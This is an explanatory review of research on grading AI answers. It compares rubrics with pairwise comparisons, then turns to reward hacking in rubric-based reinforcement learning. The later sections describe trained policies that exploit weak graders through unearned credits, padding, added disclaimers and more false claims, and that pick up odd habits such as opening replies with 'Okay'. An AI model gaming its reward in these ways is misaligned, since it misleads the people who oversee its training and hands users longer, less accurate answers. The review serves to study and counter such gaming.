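Good evidence also supports rubrics. A 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that rubrics make scores more consistent, especially if the criteria are specific to the task and the raters have examples or training. But in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) warns that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent unless the graders also discussed their standards.

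The strongest case for scoring parts comes from research on prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared simple formulas with clinicians' overall predictions about people. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of about twenty studies. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the exact weights in such formulas hardly matter, since even equal weights tend to beat experts. He thought people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them.

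Meehl and Dawes could check predictions against outcomes such as students' later grades. Most chatbot answers have no such outcome, so researchers have to either create answers with a known order of quality or treat people's overall choices as the truth. The second approach favors judges who compare whole answers, because the choices they are checked against were made the same way.

### Lawyers on legal answers

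Yang and colleagues used answers whose order of quality was known in advance. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion, from the legal AI company Harvey's private collection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, with instructions that set depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". It wrote 50 answers for each task at each level, so different lawyers usually saw different versions.

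Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with a rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
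| Single judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the pooled judgments on a task put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. Guessing would average 0. In the second row, each tie between rubric scores counts as half a correct judgment.

The rubrics look almost useless in the first row, but the gap is much smaller in the second. The difference comes from pooling. On each task, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If 17 independent judges are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled comparisons ordered 91% of the pairs of levels correctly. Their errors seem to have been nearly independent, since two lawyers comparing the same two levels agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected from independent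 judges of this accuracy.

Pooling hardly helped the rubric scores, which ordered only 57% of the pairs of levels correctly, not reliably better than guessing. Pooling averages out random errors but not errors the judges share. If a rubric gives the typical "good" answer more points than the typical "excellent" one, asking more lawyers won't correct the order, as with the 100 judges who ignored the fifth attribute.

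The first row applies to a benchmark that pools many judges. A preference dataset usually has at most a few judgments per pair, so the second row is a better guide to the value of each label.

### What went wrong with the rubrics?

Legal experts wrote the rubrics and other experts reviewed them. Each rubric had 2 to 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. To see which criteria separated the levels, Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent answers scored higher than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons, the same in 75.7% and lower in 11.1%.

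Even excluding ties, the excellent answer scored higher in just 55% of comparisons. Some of that noise arises because the comparisons mix scores from strict and lenient lawyers. Total scores didn't bunch at the top of the scale either, and ignoring deductions hardly improved the lawyers' ordering of the answers.

The rubrics probably missed much of what separated the levels. The team examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities in the instructions, mostly completeness. A lawyer checking whether a memo covers eight points has little chance to reward better judgment about those points.

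Nobody had shown that these rubrics could distinguish such answers, either. Harvey compiled the tasks and rubrics in 2024, before Claude Opus 4.6 existed. The comparison method, by contrast, had a rough trial before the lawyers started. GPT-5.4 compared sample answers in pairs and ranked excellent above good in 69 of 100 cases, and good above intermediate in 67. Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might do better. A fairer test would first try the criteria on graded answers and replace any that don't separate the grades.

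### How much of the lead was length?

The higher-level answers were also longer. Picking the longer of two answers would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but a new version of the weaker answer was now the longer of the two. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of the time at equal length, and length would account for about two-thirds of their original lead over 50%.

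A win rate of 57.0% isn't far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But nobody scored the new answers with rubrics, and length probably raises rubric scores too, since a longer answer has more room to meet the criteria. The lawyers may also have been right to change their minds, because an answer longer than the excellent one may contain more useful analysis. The experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for the extra content.

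Another objection is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. An overall impression works well when one answer is better at nearly everything, but separate scores should help more when the merits conflict, as in the ibuprofen pair. The team tested this with answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Comparisons still recovered the intended order more often (58% of the time, versus 45% for separate scores), but no lawyers judged these mixed answers.

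The results by experience raise some doubt about the intended order. Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice preferred the higher-level answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less did so in 74.6%. The groups were small, with seven and three members respectively, but the most senior lawyers should have noticed if the excellent answers were plainly better legal work.

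### Paintings and translations

The lawyers' two methods differed in two ways, since the rubric split the judgment into parts and made the lawyers score one answer at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second difference. In that study, 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist first rated 50 paintings from one to five on every attribute, then compared those paintings in pairs on the same attributes after a two-day break.

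Judges agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the judges rank the items identically, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of attribute and type of painting. Comparisons also better matched the high, medium and low tiers in which experts had placed the paintings, with 92% of triplets in the right order, against 86% for ratings.

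The comparisons took far more effort, however, at about 108 hours in total versus about 7 for the ratings. Each specialist rated a painting once per attribute but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so much of the higher agreement could come from averaging more judgments. Zhao and colleagues provide a fairer test by turning each person's ratings into choices on the same pairs. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was then 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the choices derived from ratings. This advantage is smaller, and some of it may come from practice, since the specialists always rated the paintings before comparing them.

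The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for coloration. This suggests that having a second item to compare against helps most when the standard is vague. Researchers could also use the same data to test whether parts or wholes work better, by checking whether the summed comparisons on the four specific attributes predict the expert tiers better than the comparisons of overall quality do.

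The formats can also contradict each other. Bansal and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that ratings and rankings from the same annotators disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. Some conflicts are harmless. The HelpSteer2 annotators often preferred one of two answers they had scored equally, but both can deserve a 4 even if one is slightly better. It is more worrying if someone rates A above B and then chooses B, because a finer scale would not remove that conflict.

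Comparing whole answers isn't always better. When Kreutzer and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of machine translations in 2018, the most reliable feedback was a five-point rating, adjusted for how strictly each person used the scale. The ratings were also easier for a model to learn from. Ratings may work better for translations because the source text gives raters a fixed standard, but the kind of task can't be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues later found that translators marked errors less consistently when they saw one translation at a time.

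### Model judges on the legal answers

Yang and colleagues also had eight language models judge the legal answers. All eight favored the higher level more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with a rubric. The table shows five of the models.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
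| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The Claude and Gemini models were far more accurate than the lawyers on this test, but they may simply favor long answers, as Claude and Gemini did in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. The Claude judges may also favor the style of another Claude model. Their high accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good legal judgment.

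With the rubrics, four of the five models ordered answers worse than guessing would. Deductions explain most of GPT-5.4's poor result. Intermediate, good and excellent answers earned 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points on average, in the intended order, but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, so the excellent answers had the lowest average total. GPT-5.4 counted every occurrence of a fault, which gave longer answers more chances to lose points.

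Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled rubric scores put about 71% of the pairs of levels in the right order, the same as its pooled comparisons. So for this judge, the deductions account for the whole difference between the two methods once the judgments are pooled. This doesn't show that developers should drop deductions, because a score with no penalties rewards longer answers, and in this test the longer answers were nearly always the ones supposed to win.

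### Comparing on each criterion

A judge can use a list of criteria without scoring each answer separately. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, for 3,785 pairs of programs, which one people preferred or whether they called a tie. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which reads both text and images and so could use screenshots of the running programs.

| Method | Accuracy |
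|---|---|
| Holistic comparison, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts on each program, equal weights | 47.5% |
| The same, with weights chosen by a model | 49.6% |
| The same verdicts, with a model making the final choice | 50.3% |
| Refined criteria, yes-or-no verdicts, best version | 55.0% |
| Refined criteria, programs compared on each one | 61.8% |

People preferred the first program in 45.0% of pairs, so always choosing the first program would have scored about the same as the simplest use of criteria. Yes-or-no verdicts probably produced many ties, but people called a tie in only 11.6% of cases.

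Comparing the programs on each criterion raised accuracy from 55.0% to 61.8%. The two methods also combined the verdicts differently, but that doesn't explain the gain, because the versions with yes-or-no verdicts and a model making the final choice scored only 51.2% and 53.3%. The lead over the holistic judge is only 1.4 points, which would not be statistically significant if exactly one of the two judges was right on more than about a fifth of the pairs.

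Judging more criteria also doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them, because the errors are correlated. Before any correction, Qwen favored the program shown first in 44.4% of its verdicts on single criteria and the one shown second in 31.5%. To correct for this, Li and colleagues had Qwen judge each criterion again with the programs swapped and discarded any verdict that changed.

The full method, with this filter and written guidance about what people tend to prefer, scored 66.3%. A holistic judge with the same guidance scored 64.4%, so most of the full method's 5.9-point gain over the original judge didn't require criteria.

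In one example in *CriterAlign*, a judge picks the better program but misses its main advantage. A user asks for a program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The holistic judge picks A because it is simpler. The full method picks B for its colored output and handling of edge cells.

The code for A gives the wrong result for three of the eight possible neighborhoods, so it prints a single mark drifting diagonally down the screen instead of Rule 30's spreading triangle. Li and colleagues list five of the criteria that favored B. The one closest to this error covers only whether the program applies its rule consistently to every cell. Another favored B for letting the user change the settings while the program runs, which neither program allows.

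### Good rubrics and misleading ones

A judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small models write rubrics for the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics. The table shows how often judges trained from the same two models picked the right answer, on 300 pairs that each had at least one good and one poor rubric.

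| Rubric | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges followed their rubrics, whether good or bad. But GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so a "good" rubric tended by definition to favor the right answer. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have identified the good rubrics without knowing which answer was right.

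Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to decide whether to trust a rubric. They sampled 16 rubrics for each training pair and measured how far each one moved an untrained judge towards the answer labelled as preferred in the dataset. They kept the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. They then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and the judge to recognize both kinds. If the judge considered a rubric misleading, it judged the answers again without a rubric.

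Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen judge and from 55.0% to 58.3% for the Tulu judge, compared with similar judges without rubrics. Giving those ordinary judges rubrics from their own models, which they could not reject, raised Qwen's accuracy to 75.6% but lowered Tulu's to 52.8%. Policies also improved more when the new judges labelled their DPO pairs. Length-corrected AlpacaEval scores were 40.9 instead of 38.2 for Qwen, and 25.0 instead of 19.0 for Tulu.

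Rubrics helped much more in Yuanbao Search, a search engine run by the Chinese company Tencent. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared a model's judgments with people's on 2,000 pairs of document sets for answering queries, rather than pairs of finished answers. The model agreed with people 68.7% of the time when it scored each set's usefulness directly and 79.3% when it used a rubric.

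Three models wrote answers to each query using live search results, and the system drew broad criteria from those answers. It then made the criteria more specific using the top 15 documents the search engine had found. For example, "performance" might become a particular speed increase for a new tablet. Removing this second step lowered agreement to 74.3%. Removing the criteria for faults lowered it to 72.8%, whereas in the legal study, deductions put GPT-5.4's scores in the wrong order. Weighting the criteria equally lowered agreement only to 79.0%, much as Dawes would have predicted.

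### When do criteria help?

The results depend heavily on what the judge would do without a rubric. Adding a rubric helped in Yuanbao Search and in the policy training by Gunjal and colleagues, where a judge without one had to score each item alone. Scoring each answer separately did worse in the legal study and *CriterAlign*, where a judge without a rubric could compare two answers. A second answer can partly replace a rubric, because it shows what the first one could have included.

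The criteria also have to cover the differences between the items being judged. Lu and colleagues based theirs on documents the search engine had found for the same query, and people judged the sets on usefulness, timeliness, authority and freshness, which a rubric can describe. The legal rubrics were written before the answers and mostly checked completeness. Refining a rubric with two strong answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, should help because the criteria can then cover how those answers differ.

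If the answers are close, the best-supported way to use criteria is to compare the answers on each one. This worked better than yes-or-no verdicts for the model judge in *CriterAlign*, and the painting specialists agreed more when they compared each attribute than when they rated it. In training, though, comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 verdicts per criterion, instead of the 16 needed to judge each answer separately.

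Rubrics can be worth using even where comparisons give a better order. Nagl accepts the result of the legal study but still recommends rubrics as the default for grading law exams. A candidate in Germany is entitled to the essential reasons for a grade, and an examiner can check and correct a verdict on one criterion. If the examiner instead chose between two exam papers, the candidate would learn only that the other paper was better.

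## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

An examiner who notices that a criterion was wrongly marked as met can correct the verdict. During training nobody makes that correction, so the policy is rewarded for the answer and learns to write more answers like it.

Training on a rubric can fail in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, it might accept "your doctor may want to keep an eye on your kidneys" as a mention of a blood test. Or the rubric may leave out something that matters. All five original criteria for the ibuprofen question reward including something, so an answer could meet all five, recommend twice the safe dose, and still get full marks. A better grader would fix only the first problem, because in the second the grader is already applying the rubric correctly.

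### Credit that the answer didn't earn

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, all with ready-made rubrics. In each field, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

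A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics but had no part in the training. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

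To see what the policy was learning, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had only just begun to credit, and asked what share of them the whole panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j n_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j n_j}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The variable $n_j$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. The variable $f_j$ is 1 if all three panel models grade the answer as failing the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader newly credits the kidney warning (3 points), the safer painkiller (2) and the blood test (1), and the painkiller is the only one that all three panel models reject. The rate is then 2/6, or 33%.

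With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine under the weak grader.

Part of such a rise could be harmless, because the rate goes up whenever real improvement slows, even if the grader gets no worse. Suppose 100 criteria of equal weight had no credit at the last checkpoint, and the grader wrongly credits a tenth of those an answer fails. If the policy newly meets 15 of them, the grader credits those 15 and about 8.5 others, so 36% of the new credit is wrong. If the policy newly meets only 5, 66% is wrong. But the weak grader's own reward climbed until the end of training, while the panel's reward levelled off. False credits that merely came and went would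 not have kept raising the weak grader's reward.

The damage also appeared on a separate test, HealthBench, where the untrained policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still clearly better than the untrained policy. The policy trained with the strong grader peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-grader policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give a loss of about a fifth.

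The strong grader's remaining 15–21% may partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders rather than error. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on another set of answers, the strong grader scored 80.2 on a standard accuracy measure (macro-F1), and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The weak grader scored 76.3 on the same test, about four points below the strong grader, yet the panel rejected roughly seven times as many of its credits in training. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can become a large one once a policy has learned which errors the grader misses.

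Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader and reliably reproduced reward hacking, which makes it easier to tell when the hacking begins.

### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, then sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples below illustrate each kind with the ibuprofen question.

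| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Suggests a safer painkiller and explains why it is safer | "Try paracetamol instead" |
| Filling in something the answer never stated | 34.6% | Mentions a blood test | "Your doctor may want to keep an eye on your kidneys" |
| Accepting a related point as the required one | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen can work against the blood-pressure tablet | "Ibuprofen can interact with other medicines" |

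The proportions were similar for the two graders and hardly changed during training. The team concludes that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than of one model. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its content, which probably made the explanations more alike.

Splitting a compound criterion in two should prevent the first kind of error. Merging narrow criteria into broader ones, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, could cause more of these errors unless the grader checks every part.

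Some errors are much cruder. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) examined training logs, one of which includes a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion requires the answer to say that they should not. The answer said that overriding her could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96.

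### Using two graders

Liu and colleagues used such disagreements to correct the reward. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 5. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training. After training with the same rubrics, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five graders was used.

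Their method combines two graders and makes two corrections. The first uses each grader's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, so the team took the average rating under those probabilities and gave each grader the weight

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of the rating. Suppose one grader is certain of a 4, and the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. The second has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so it gets half the weight of the first. The combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5.

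The second correction drops an answer from training if the graders' scores differ too much. In medicine, the limit was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. GRPO treats a dropped answer as exactly average for its group, so the policy learns nothing from it.

| Reward in medical training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, dropping disagreements between the two | 0.342 |
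| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Dropping answers on which the graders disagreed helped slightly, even when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward. Weighting by confidence without dropping any answers did a little worse than either grader alone. Together, the two corrections raised the score by 2.5 points over the best single grader, at about a quarter of the cost of grading with the larger GPT-4o. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 0.335. Because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, the team repeated it with a model from another company. The combined method still led, 0.355 to 0.332, while the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

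The medical gain is less certain than it looks, because scores rose and fell as the team varied the limit on disagreement. With another pair of graders, the model scored 0.314 on a smaller test when no answers were dropped, 0.273 when 2% were dropped, and 0.330 when 5% were dropped. Dropping 2% of answers is unlikely to lower the score by four points, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs anyway. The published error margins for HealthBench cover the choice of test prompts but not this variation.

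Liu and colleagues also got a worse policy when training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader (0.322) than with GPT-4o-mini (0.339), the reverse of what Mahmoud and colleagues found. The test grader may have favored the policy trained with it. A weak grader mostly harms the policy late in training, and these runs were also very short, with 6,400 graded answers each, compared with about a million in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

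### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the second failure by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Without the rubric, the models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

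| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. The team sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, by 34.9 points. Rezaei and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance in their rubrics, which is one reason they add criteria during training.

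A rubric that awards points for meeting criteria but doesn't penalize false claims gives the model a reason to keep writing. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 40% chance of meeting another one-point criterion and a 20% chance of containing a false claim. Under this rubric, the paragraph adds 0.4 points on average. With a three-point penalty for a false claim, it would lose 0.2 points on average, and the model would score higher by stopping.

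The trained policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims. But the evidence connecting this to the rubrics is correlational. For a given prompt, checkpoints that satisfied more of the "include this" criteria also had longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) and more false claims (0.20). Criteria satisfied and length both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The team hasn't yet retrained the policy with more weight on faults, which would test the explanation directly.

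The share of claims that were false also didn't rise, and its correlation with these criteria was −0.01. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so an answer three times as long gets a lower score even if the same share of its claims is false. A patient still reads more false claims, but the cause seems to be longer answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

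The judges without rubrics also had strong guidance. Their instructions defined conciseness and relevance as qualities to score, and required them to score an answer listing many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This standard is sensible, but it comes close to describing the trained policy's weaknesses. Models often favor long answers, as in the health comparison with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so it is hard to predict what these judges would have chosen with neutral instructions. No people compared the answers.

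The preference for the original was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where it won about 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The prompts themselves may be the reason, since the trained policy wrote much shorter answers to them, averaging 3,444 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that effects are smaller there because HealthBench has more criteria for faults, but this is less likely because those criteria played no part in training and judges without a rubric didn't see them.

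### Do preference reward models do any better?

Reward models trained on people's choices have the same basic problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against one reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" model that stood in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. Zhang and colleagues note that the study found this both in reinforcement learning and when a model picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

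Later researchers tried to make reward models harder to exploit, for instance by combining several, but the problem persists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a much newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write counselling replies, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' choices. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". A second policy, trained on people's choices between short stories, put the word "galactic" in almost every story it wrote.

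Better preference data didn't solve this. The team added about 15,000 pairs that favored good replies without the bad habits over replies with them, then retrained the reward model. The new policy exploited that reward model too, mostly through different habits.

Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy on both kinds of reward, and their tests use different scales, so the sizes of the declines don't show which reward is easier to exploit. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with preference reward models starting from the same model, but they used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, which gives a policy less opportunity to find outputs that a grader scores wrongly.

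The closest comparison under reinforcement learning is a small test by Liu and colleagues, who used the same models as judges to rate answers with a rubric or choose between two answers. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, choosing did slightly better than rating with GPT-4o-mini (0.312 to 0.296), slightly worse with DeepSeek (0.306 to 0.317) and far worse with Gemini (0.172 to 0.310). The team calls the choices "non-rubric", but its published instructions give the judge a rubric in these runs. A separate Gemini run without a rubric scored 0.246, below the untrained model's 0.266. The choices came from models rather than people, and the test measured only a final score, so it doesn't show which reward keeps working longer during training.

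### Stopping early or changing the target

If a policy improves and then gets worse, the simplest remedy is to stop training before the decline. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising even as the policy gets worse. A panel can detect the decline, but this takes three expensive verdicts per criterion at every checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

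$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token, and the mean is over answers that the policy writes when given the rubric. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Under the weak grader, $\Delta$ peaked in the middle of training and then stalled or fell, much like the panel's reward. In all four main runs, the two peaks were within 100 steps of each other.

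The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak grader never got above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The model evidently had much of the necessary knowledge and needed to learn which parts to mention.

Another option is to vary the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) removed a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step and scored every answer in a group on the criteria that remained. On average, this doesn't change which answers come out ahead, but it makes a lead that rests on one criterion less reliable. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, a four-point lead from a single criterion either stays at four points or disappears, while a lead of one point on each of four criteria usually shrinks to between one and three points.

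In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token.

| Run | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric at every step | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a policy ten points better than the late average with dropout. Some of the ordinary run's collapse in science may also have come from truncation, since all its late answers hit the length limit.

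The team also tried POW3R, which raises the weight of criteria on which the current answers differ. Its late average in medicine was 27.0, lower than with no change. This is only one run, but it suggests a risk in giving more weight to criteria that separate answers, because a criterion will separate answers very well if only some of them have fooled the grader on it.

### Penalties for faults

Early stopping doesn't help if the rubric leaves out a fault that grows from the start of training. There is little direct evidence that the obvious remedy, adding criteria for faults, works. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing their fault criteria made no difference.

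The best support comes from Baldo and colleagues, who added penalties to a preference reward instead of a rubric. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one penalty at a time, and the system retired a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggered it. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{pref}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

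The counselling policy's final average was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The same model had written the penalties and graded the test, but a different grader, Kimi-K3, also scored the penalized policy higher, by 4.05 to 3.59. In creative writing, the penalties raised the final average from 56.0 to 60.8. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, and these results don't show that penalties would repair a rubric. Still, it makes sense to use people's choices to reward qualities that are hard to write down, and explicit criteria to rule out faults that the policy has started to exploit.

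A simple formula may be enough to control length. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's rubric rewards, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on the smaller HealthBench test rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The increase could be noise, but the shorter answers didn't lower the score.

### Keeping an overall comparison

A developer can also have a judge periodically compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric. Because the result isn't used as a reward, the policy can't learn the judge's weaknesses. In the medical run with the strong grader, this comparison revealed the decline in quality that the rubric had missed.

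But evaluations can disagree about whether training helped. On the same HealthBench prompts, that policy's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while judges without the rubric slightly preferred the original. It can be hard to know which result to believe, because HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion and those judges had instructions to penalize padding. A developer's decision to release or discard the trained policy would depend on which evaluation they trusted.

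People, ideally clinicians or patients, would have to break the tie. If they truly preferred one model's answers 57% of the time, about 400 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At the lawyers' median pace of 1.9 minutes per comparison, this would take about 13 hours.
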